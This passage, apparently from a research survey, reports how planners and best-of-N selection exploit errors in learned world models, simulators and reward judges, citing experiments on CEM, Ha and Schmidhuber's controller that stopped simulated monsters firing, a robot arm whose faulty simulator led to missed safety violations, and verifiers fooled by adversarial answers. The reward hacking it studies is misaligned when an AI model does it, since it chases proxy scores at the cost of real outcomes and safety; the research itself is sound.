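Replanning removes almost all of the check's benefit on Wall, but not on Cube. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get much worse. CEM's first plan then solves 54% of the problems without the check and 66% with it, but a second attempt brings the totals to 88% and 89%. On Cube, the check raises success with replanning from 70% to 81%. Replanning is an attractive remedy when a failed attempt leaves the agent free to try again, as it does in a simulated room, but it can't undo an action that breaks something.

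The check raised CEM's success on Reacher only from 37% to 41%. Joint torques affect the arm's movement in more complicated ways, so their sum is a poorer summary of what happened. Among the six combinations with low adversarial rates, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes seemed to do harm. Success fell from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT, from 100% to 92% on PointMaze, and from 86% to 80% for MPPI on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not applying the check to planners with a low rate. Measuring the rate requires executing the plans from every round, which is easy in a simulator but could be slow or dangerous with a real machine.

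### An agent that cheated in its own learned game

Years earlier, researchers had seen learned models mislead a search. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model to imitate a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game. They searched over the controller's 1,088 weights, so each candidate was a policy rather than a sequence of actions.

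In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which probably made them easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted state.

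| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored 210. At such a low temperature, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so nearly every controller got a perfect score and the search had nothing to learn from. That result is therefore not really an example of a clever exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. The best temperature is hard to know in advance, however, and Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing controllers in the real game.

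### Search that follows the slope

CEM uses only the predicted cost of each candidate. Because a world model is a neural network, a program can also calculate how a small change to each action would change that cost, then adjust all the actions at once to lower it. This is called gradient search, and it usually lowers the predicted cost with far fewer predictions than CEM.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argued that a more efficient search is more likely to exploit the model's errors. They described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one experiment, they trained a model on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor, then used 10,000 rounds of gradient search to plan an increase in production. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The simulated plant behaved very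 differently from what the model had predicted and exceeded its pressure limit.

Their remedy was to penalize unfamiliar behavior. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded sequences of observations and actions. This network changes familiar sequences only slightly and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gradient search failed completely without the penalty but scored 12,796 with it. The penalty also raised CEM's score from 10,955 to 12,967, but this is weaker evidence because the scores varied by about 3,000 points. On a simple task with only one number to control at each step, neither method exploited the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

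When Boney and colleagues used the penalty while the agent was still learning, it improved very quickly at first, then stopped after about ten attempts. They think the agent stopped improving partly because the penalty discouraged it from trying anything new, which would have given it data to improve its model.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's ability to compare plans from its usefulness in a long gradient search. They studied a planner that guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They ran up to 90 steps of gradient search from 720 saved situations and executed the resulting actions. The actual distance from the target, measured in the model's latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance fell from about 16.7 to 6.7 over the whole search, and nearly all the later steps reduced only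 this predicted distance.

They then gave the same model eight candidate plans at a time and checked how well it ranked them. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the actual results, and a random one would average 0. The correlation was 0.41 for recorded actions and −0.03 for the winners of eight gradient searches. The model hadn't changed, but its predicted costs were no longer useful for telling apart the plans that the search had selected.

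Recorded actions weren't good candidates either, because they weren't aimed at the current goal. The best-ranked one typically ended further from the target than the gradient search did. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network on recordings to propose plans for a given goal. They used the world model only to choose among the proposals, so the method is best-of-N with a carefully chosen base distribution. The results below cover three separately trained models and 450 attempts at the maze per method.

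| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 44.7% |
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | 67.6% |
| Best of a pool of proposals | 78.7% |
| Five gradient steps on each proposal, then the best | 89.1% |

The last method used about 1/26 as much computation as the long gradient search. A little gradient search clearly helps, and in a separate test with one model, two steps did slightly better than ten or twenty. The penalty for moving away from the original proposal may also help, since it keeps the search near plans that resemble the recordings.

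In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example of how following a gradient can exploit a model's errors. Their planner can adjust the intermediate states in a plan as well as the actions. When they followed the gradient for a state far from the goal, a tiny change to that state's numbers made the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without doing anything. So they blocked that gradient and let the planner use only the gradient for actions, which was better behaved.

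### Retraining on the planner's own proposals

Soares argued that wrong predictions are a milder fault than wrong goals, because feedback tends to correct the predictions. Retraining tests this directly. If a search chooses plans that lead to situations the model predicts badly, the developers can carry out those plans, record what happens and add the recordings to the training data. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed such a loop for tasks harder than the ones in their paper.

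Parthasarathy and colleagues tried it with DINO-WM. They took the start and end of a recorded sequence, had a gradient planner propose actions to get from one to the other, ran the actions in the simulator, and retrained the model on the results. They compared this with training on worst-case changes, which needs no simulator. That method shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome.

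The table gives success on 50 problems per task, with replanning.

| Model and search method | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient search | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Retrained on the planner's proposals, gradient search | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Trained on worst-case changes, gradient search | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Original model, CEM | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining the model on the planner's proposals helped only on PointMaze, and only with replanning. With a single plan, success there fell from 24% to 14%. On PushT, the original model made larger errors on planned sequences than on recorded ones. Retraining removed that difference, but success stayed at 76%, so accurate predictions on average were evidently not enough to guide the search.

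Parthasarathy and colleagues think roughness in the predicted cost is part of the explanation. If the cost jumps up and down as the actions change slightly, a gradient search can get stuck or follow a misleading slope. Training the model on worst-case changes made the cost vary more smoothly, and gradient search then matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time.

The choice of new data may matter too. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to a recorded action that brought the model's predicted outcome closer to the recorded one. The recorded action produced that outcome, so if the model predicts that a nearby action would come closer to it, the model probably favors that action wrongly. The researchers ran these actions in the simulator and used the results to retrain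 a model first trained on only 5% of the original data. On Reacher and Cube, this led to better planning than retraining on random action changes of the same size in the same situations.

That comparison isolates the direction of the change, so it is good evidence that developers can use a model's mistaken preferences to choose which data to collect. Parthasarathy and colleagues collected whole plans instead, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Both found the correct outcomes in a simulator, where the misleading actions did no damage, but a developer with only a physical robot would have to let the robot carry out those actions.

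## A robot arm that chooses actions with a faulty simulator

Soares argues that wrong predictions are a milder fault than wrong goals, for two reasons. Feedback tends to correct a program's false picture of the world, and until it does, the false picture makes the program worse at carrying out its plans, including harmful ones. Soares therefore expects the damage to be "self-limiting". Neither limit applies to a wrong goal, and an accurate picture of the world helps a program with a wrong goal do more of the wrong thing.

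The first part, about correction, holds only if the program receives the results, the error lowers its score, and it can learn a more accurate model. The second part, about damage, holds only if the false belief interferes with the plan. It often does, but a robot arm that fails to predict a collision with someone's hand can still reach the cup behind it. In the same talk, Soares also warns that small inaccuracies become more dangerous once a system takes into account that people can help or hinder it and that its actions affect what they believe.

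### When no available hypothesis is true

Demski objected to Bayesian corrections because a program much simpler than its world may have no true hypothesis among those it considers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask in *Embedded Agency* what such a program can still learn. It lacks realizability, which means giving the true hypothesis some probability from the start.

Even without realizability, Bayes' rule limits how much worse the program's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it considers. If the program starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of one in 1,000, then it assigns any series of observations, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantees little about the program's beliefs, which may swing back and forth forever. Its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may also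 be badly wrong.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the program considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses, heads and tails commonly differ by ten, which is enough to put the odds at nearly 5,000 to 1. If the odds favor the first hypothesis, the program will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, and lose 10 cents on average each time. Enough tails will reverse the odds, but then the program will lose money by betting on tails. As Soares says, its losses give it a reason to improve, but it can't switch to a correct hypothesis because it doesn't have one.

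An error that makes a good action look bad can also last, because the program doesn't take the action and so gets no result that would correct the error. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem for programs that reason about their own choices, but it also affects a delivery van whose map wrongly shows the motorway as closed.

### How a false belief can become a wrong goal

When a program learns its goal from people, wrong predictions can lead to a wrong goal, though Soares's argument treats the two as separate faults. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what someone does and infers what they want. This requires a model of how people choose, and Steinhardt and Evans show how errors in that model lead to wrong conclusions about people's values.

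In one example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The program assumes that she acts rationally, apart from some random noise. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the program assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. A second program, which allows for Alice giving too much weight to the immediate tedium of the task, never assigns this a high probability.

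Testing the program's predictions may not reveal the mistake. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a program that models them as enjoying boring work predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A program that models the goal correctly could easily do worse because of small errors elsewhere. Steinhardt and Evans argue that even unlimited data wouldn't always help. In their example, a smoker named Bob would keep smoking under almost any circumstances, so the theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior very well, though he may be addicted instead.

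Soares would count the result as a wrong goal, so these examples don't contradict the argument. But they mean a false belief about people can end up in the scoring function, and then the program's own score no longer reveals it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two faults mathematically. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. It proves that for every such reversal, some wrong scoring function would reverse the same two policies even if the model were perfect. The converse is false. For example, if a scoring function rewards the act of pressing the wrong button, the program will choose that button whatever it predicts will happen next, and no prediction error could cause the same reversal with the right scoring function. Wrong goals can therefore cause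 more kinds of reversal, which fits Soares's ranking, but a particular reversal is no less harmful when a prediction error causes it.

They also calculate how large the reversals can get. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 1 percentage point. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 10 points. When one policy scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in the world, the two leads can't both exceed about 0.8 points. If the program plans further ahead, with each step counting 0.99 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 100 and the same model error raises that limit to about 50.

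### Sixty tasks and three faulty simulators

An experiment by Khattar and colleagues provides evidence on the second part of Soares's argument, though they didn't design it to test that argument. They studied a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as a rule against touching a person's hand. A trained policy used camera images and a written instruction to generate N candidate movements. A simulator predicted the next five control steps of each movement, and the program scored the predictions, weighting safety and progress equally. The arm carried out the best-scoring movement for five steps before the process repeated.

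The policy, the scoring rule and the world stayed the same throughout. Only the simulator that ranked the candidates had errors, and the researchers introduced three kinds:

- Position noise: random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each coordinate of the predicted object positions.
- Weak response: the predicted arm moved less than the real one in response to the same command.
- Strong response: the predicted arm moved more than the real one.

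The "real" world was also a simulation, so they could test a perfect simulator as well and recompute the score of every chosen movement without the errors. They ran each of 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty) ten times, with N between 1 and 75. When N is 1, the program has no choice to make, so the simulator makes no difference.

| Simulator | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
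|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Weak response | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Strong response | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty simulator was slightly better than not choosing at all. Chance could explain much of this gain, because a percentage based on 600 episodes can easily be off by two points. The faulty simulators achieved about half of the perfect simulator's gain in safe completion (3.2 of 6.0 points), but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations (1.2 of 5.8 points). Even with the perfect simulator, safe completion reached only about 50%, and five candidates were enough to reach that level, so the policy was probably the main limit on success.

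### Where more candidates made things worse

The average hides some large falls:

| Tasks | Simulator error | N | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes at each N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest human-safety tasks | Strong response | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Easiest obstacle tasks | Strong response | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
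| Placing a banana | Weak response | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, because they showed the effect. The largest falls among many noisy comparisons are likely to be overestimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to this way of picking examples too. With the soda can, the arm's successes fell from five in ten to one in ten. If the true success rate were 30% at both values of N, there would still be about a 2% chance of at least five successes at the first value and at most one at the second. With 60 cases and three kinds of error to look through, a few such falls could easily appear by luck.

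The result for the human-safety tasks is stronger than the one for the obstacle tasks, where the fall became weaker with more repetitions. With 18 repetitions per case, safe completion in the human-safety tasks still fell from 77% to 64% with the faulty simulator, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect one. The 18 repetitions probably include the original ten, so this isn't a fully independent check.

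In both groups with the strong-response error, the average predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. Adding candidates to a fixed list can't lower its highest score, so the arm must have reached situations where even the best candidates scored lower. The frying pan is a clearer case of reward hacking. As N grew, the average predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score without the error fell from 0.004 to −0.001. With the perfect simulator, the arm placed the pan every time.

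### Violations that the simulator doesn't predict

An unsafe movement can win as an accepted unsafe choice, whose violation the simulator predicts, or as a missed one, whose violation it doesn't. Suppose the program has three candidates:

| Movement | Predicted violation | Actual violation | Progress score | Total predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
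| C | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The program chooses B, a missed unsafe choice. If B weren't available, it would choose C, an accepted unsafe choice. A safeguard that discards every movement with a predicted violation, then chooses the remaining one that makes the most progress, would rule out C but still choose B. This safeguard never changes a missed unsafe choice, because the chosen movement has no predicted violation and already makes the most progress of the movements that look safe.

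Khattar and colleagues tested this on the 40 cases at the two easier levels. For position noise, they took the decisions saved from runs with 75 candidates and applied the filter to the first five candidates, then to more. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with all 75. Some of that rise may come from 268 decisions that they left out at five candidates because none of the five looked safe, whereas with all 75, every decision had at least one candidate that did. For the other two errors, they did separate runs for each number of candidates, and missed choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak response and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

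They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's own predictions can filter out these choices. This is true of rules that use only the predicted violations, but seems too strong as a general claim. A rule could also use the predicted positions and require the arm to stay 20 cm from a hand instead of just not touching it. That would probably catch some missed violations but also reject many safe movements. To catch them reliably, the program needs information that doesn't share the simulator's error, such as a reading from another sensor.

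### Softer selection and new weights

One possible remedy is for the program to choose among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score / σ), instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Here σ is the typical spread of scores among candidates. At β = 16, a candidate whose score is a tenth of σ higher than another's is about five times as likely to be chosen. A lower β makes the choice more random.

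Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that helps explain why this could work:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − (standard deviation of the errors) × s

Gains are relative to choosing a candidate at random, and s measures how strongly the rule favors some candidates. To derive the bound, let wᵢ be N times the probability of choosing candidate i. The predicted gain minus the true gain is then the average, over all candidates, of (wᵢ − 1) times the difference between candidate i's error and the average error. Since s is the root mean square of wᵢ − 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this average is at most s times the standard deviation of the errors.

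For a rule that picks at random among the best k of N candidates, s = √(N/k − 1). With 75 candidates, s is 8.6 for picking the single best and 2.5 for picking among the best ten. If the scores are roughly normal, the single best is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the bound guarantees a gain only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than 0.28 times that of the scores. The best ten average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit rises to about 0.63. Picking the single best may still work better in practice, since the bound assumes the worst possible pattern of errors.

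The table compares the strict rule with the softer settings that Khattar and colleagues highlight, all with 75 candidates.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, strict | Safe completion, softer | Violations, strict | Violations, softer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Weak response (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Strong response (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

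The improvement is modest, and no single β was best for every error and both measures. With two of the faulty simulators, softer selection completed the task safely more often than strict selection did with the perfect simulator (49.8%). If that isn't luck, the simulator's errors weren't the only problem. The score covers only the next five steps, so the movement with the highest score may be a poor choice even when the predictions are right.

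The researchers also fitted new weights on safety and progress for each kind of error, using saved decisions and scores from the correct simulator. This remedy therefore requires some access to correct predictions. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with the strong-response error, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75 with the new weights, whereas it had fallen from 82% to 70% with the original ones.

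Across all the evaluation cases, the results were mixed. The comparison here is with softer selection at β = 16 and the original weights.

| Simulator error | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Weak response | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Strong response | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

With position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero. The predicted violations were evidently so unreliable that ignoring them gave better scores on the saved decisions. The new weights also changed how strictly the program favored high scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

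### Whether the damage limited itself

The researchers set the simulators' errors in advance, and the simulators couldn't learn from what the arm did. The experiment therefore can't test Soares's claim that wrong predictions tend to correct themselves, only the claim that they limit the damage until then.

With 75 candidates, none of the faulty simulators made the arm less successful or less safe on average than it was without any search. This may be due more to the policy than to the false predictions. The policy was trained on these tasks and generated every candidate, so even a badly chosen movement was fairly ordinary. The planners that searched freely inside a learned world model did not have this protection.

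The banana task may be a counterexample to the idea that incompetence limits the harm. The arm placed the banana in every episode, but the number of episodes with a violation rose from four in ten to eight in ten. The false predictions made the arm less safe without making it less successful at the task. Ten episodes are weak evidence, but the same thing could happen in other tasks, because a program can correctly predict how to finish a task while wrongly predicting what it will hit on the way.

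A simulator that did learn could probably correct some of these errors. If the arm detected each contact, the measured safety score would be lower than predicted after every missed unsafe choice. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) attributes errors in learned models mainly to gaps in their data, and reports adapting one to entirely new environments with as few as 50 recorded attempts. This supports Soares's view that developers can correct wrong predictions, although retraining a model on its planner's proposals has had mixed results. A real robot, though, would commit safety violations while collecting this feedback. It would also keep making the accepted unsafe choices, because the simulator already predicts those correctly.

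### A correct simulator with a wrong scorer

Bakshi and Bose ran nearly the opposite experiment. Their planner predicted outcomes correctly, using the true simulator, but scored plans with a network trained on judgments by people or a program about which of two clips was better. The planner started from a policy that imitated recorded behavior, drew 256 variations of that policy's plan, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. A gentle search spread the weight over many plans, while a hard search put nearly all of it on the highest-scoring one.

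The table shows true return, the total reward by the correct standard.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy, no search | Gentle search, learned scorer | Hard search, learned scorer | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
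| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned scorer did worse than the imitating policy on all five tasks. On the hopper, the search itself caused part of the shortfall, since it did worse there even with a perfect scorer. Harder search helped on another task, opening a window.

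The most accurate scorer, trained on one person's labels for the drawer task, gave the worst result. It agreed with 97% of the judgments held back for testing, yet hard search with it left the drawer shut in all 20 runs. The person couldn't decide between the two clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers instead ranked every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. When they ranked by true return but left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. The planner mostly compares similar plans, so it depends on the close distinctions that the person couldn't make.

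The same effect appeared in best-of-N. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, picking the highest-scoring of 16 or more candidate actions was worse than taking one at random, for both the drawer and the plate. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, it was better than random at every N.

Bakshi and Bose also replaced the true simulator with a learned one on two tasks, so wrong predictions can be roughly compared with wrong scores. All figures are for hard search.

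| Task | Both correct | Learned simulator only | Learned scorer only | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 980 | 688 | 262 | 255 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,090 | 1,013 | 504 | 650 |

The planner beat the imitating policy when it had a correct scorer, despite its imperfect predictions. With a learned scorer, it did worse than that policy even when its predictions were perfect. On the drawer, the learned scorer did less harm when the predictions were also imperfect, as Soares's argument would suggest, but with so few runs this could be chance. Overall the comparison favors Soares, though a better scorer or a worse simulator could have reversed it.

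Feedback can also improve a wrong scorer, but only if it comes from someone who knows the right answer. In the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer rated the arm's behavior higher as the true return fell, so the problem could not be detected from the score alone. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behavior, the true return of hard search rose from 504 to 834.

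They also tried using human judgments to decide how far to rely on the scorer. A person compared 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, and the planner searched less strongly if the scorer often disagreed with that person. When the person who had labeled the training clips made the comparisons, the planner searched too strongly and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. When a second person made them, the planner hardly searched at all and opened the drawer every time.

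## Choosing among a language model's answers with an imperfect judge

Learned scorers like those that misled Bakshi and Bose's planner are more commonly used in best-of-N as judges that choose among a language model's answers. Even a rough judge can greatly improve accuracy, but in several experiments accuracy peaked and then fell as N grew. Whether it falls depends on the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones.

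### How a judge learns to score answers

Developers train judges in two main ways. For a reward model, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the model learns to score that answer higher. A verifier learns from answers marked right or wrong, and estimates the probability that a new answer is right.

In terms of the general rule, the action is giving a particular answer, and the judge's score stands in for the predicted value of giving it. The match is loose in one respect, because a judge produces a single number rather than first predicting what would follow from an answer and then scoring that prediction. Nobody can therefore separate its errors of prediction from its errors of scoring, the way Khattar and colleagues did for the robot arm. The match is closer for a mathematics problem, because if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the probability that an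 answer is right is also its expected value.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a verifier on school mathematics. Their method works like this:

1. Train a language model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each of those problems, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
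3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.
4. For a new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

With 6-billion-parameter models, this did slightly better than single answers from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. Some labels are wrong, because a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct. The verifier may also rely on fairly crude cues. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which would be surprising if the verifier had to check each step carefully.

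When Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions, accuracy rose until there were about 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions helped, since a single overrated solution could no longer decide the result. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

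### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring such a decline precisely requires many true scores, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" judge had 6 billion parameters and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of those comparisons to train smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then chose answers with a small judge and treated the gold judge's score as the true value.

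They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the generator's ordinary answers. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives its value. Let u be an answer's percentile, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. Without selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N answers falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N × u^(N − 1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

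KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the average of ln u for the best of N answers, which is −1/N. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It does not depend on the judge's quality, so a good judge moves the answers as far from the generator as a useless one does.

Gao and colleagues found that the average true value, relative to an unselected answer, followed a simple curve:

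true value = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The coefficient α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. This form was chosen using up to 1,000 samples, then tested with up to 60,000, which raises the divergence from about 6 to about 10. The curve predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the old data.

According to the formula, true value peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows slowly with N, the decline can take many samples. If ten samples are best, choosing among about 740 is no better than taking a single sample. If 100 are best, that point comes at about 5 million.

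Larger judges had a smaller β, and judges with more training data led to better answers. A judge of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were already better, but the true value of its selected answers peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the judge's scores wouldn't make true value fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, which here means that the judge fails on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the judge would then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

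The true value in this experiment was only another model's score. A real judge can also learn mistakes from the people who label its training data, and the experiment can't measure how much harm those mistakes do.

### The best right answer against the best wrong one

The formula describes the decline but doesn't predict which judges will cause one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) addresses this for questions that have a right answer. It starts from the fact that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

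Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and a random right answer outscores a random wrong one with probability q. With one sample, accuracy is p. With two, the program succeeds if both answers are right, or if only one is right and it scores higher, so accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. A second sample therefore improves accuracy exactly when q is above one half, meaning that the judge is better than a coin toss at comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

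With very many samples, only the top scores matter, and a judge that usually ranks right answers higher can still give its very highest scores to wrong ones. This leads to four typical patterns:

| | Right answers get the very highest scores | Wrong answers get the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers usually score higher | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers usually score higher | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

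Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Right answers usually score higher if μ_c is greater than μ_w. But the highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so for large enough n the highest score usually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as n grows if right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

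To estimate when wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two typical top scores equal:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.3, n* is about 260. So a modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can change n* greatly.

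The crossover isn't the exact optimum. The table gives the accuracy for both cases when half of the generator's answers are right and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Samples | Accuracy if the spreads differ by 0.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Accuracy if they differ by 0.3 (n* ≈ 260) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 69% |
| 15 | 61% | 71% |
| 100 | 45% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 57% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at five samples, close to n*. In the second, it peaks at about 15, far below n*, and has dropped to 64% by 260 samples. The formula gives the number of samples at which the top wrong score catches up, but accuracy can start to fall well before that. The formula also doesn't account for how often the generator is right. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, n* was close to the best number of samples, so it can be a useful rough guide, but a developer who relied on it in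 the second case would draw far too many samples.

In a test of which pattern real judges follow, the judges scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a generator and a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71%, wrong answers also had the larger spread of scores, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as the judge chooses among more answers.

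Even so, for four judges with fully reported figures, average accuracy over all problems was higher at 8,192 samples than at 32. This is consistent with the theory, because the crossover can come extremely late. For example, n* is about 270,000 when the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.2. Many of the real score distributions also failed a test for normality, so the 71% is only a rough estimate of how often more sampling would eventually do harm.

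### Where more selection stops helping

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* approaches the problem through the percentile u. It defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true value falls although the predicted score and the divergence keep rising. If r(u) is the average true value of answers at percentile u, the threshold for best-of-N is the N at which

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N − 1) du = 0

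The left side is the rate at which average true value changes as N grows. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive above percentile e^(−1/N) and negative below it, so a slightly larger N makes answers above that percentile more likely and answers below it less likely. The threshold is near the 90th percentile for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. A larger N helps as long as the answers that become more likely are better, on a weighted average, than those that become less likely.

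A developer can solve this equation with a set of answers that have both the judge's scores and true scores. The true scores might come from people or from a slower, more accurate judge. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, does this once and then uses the resulting setting for new questions.

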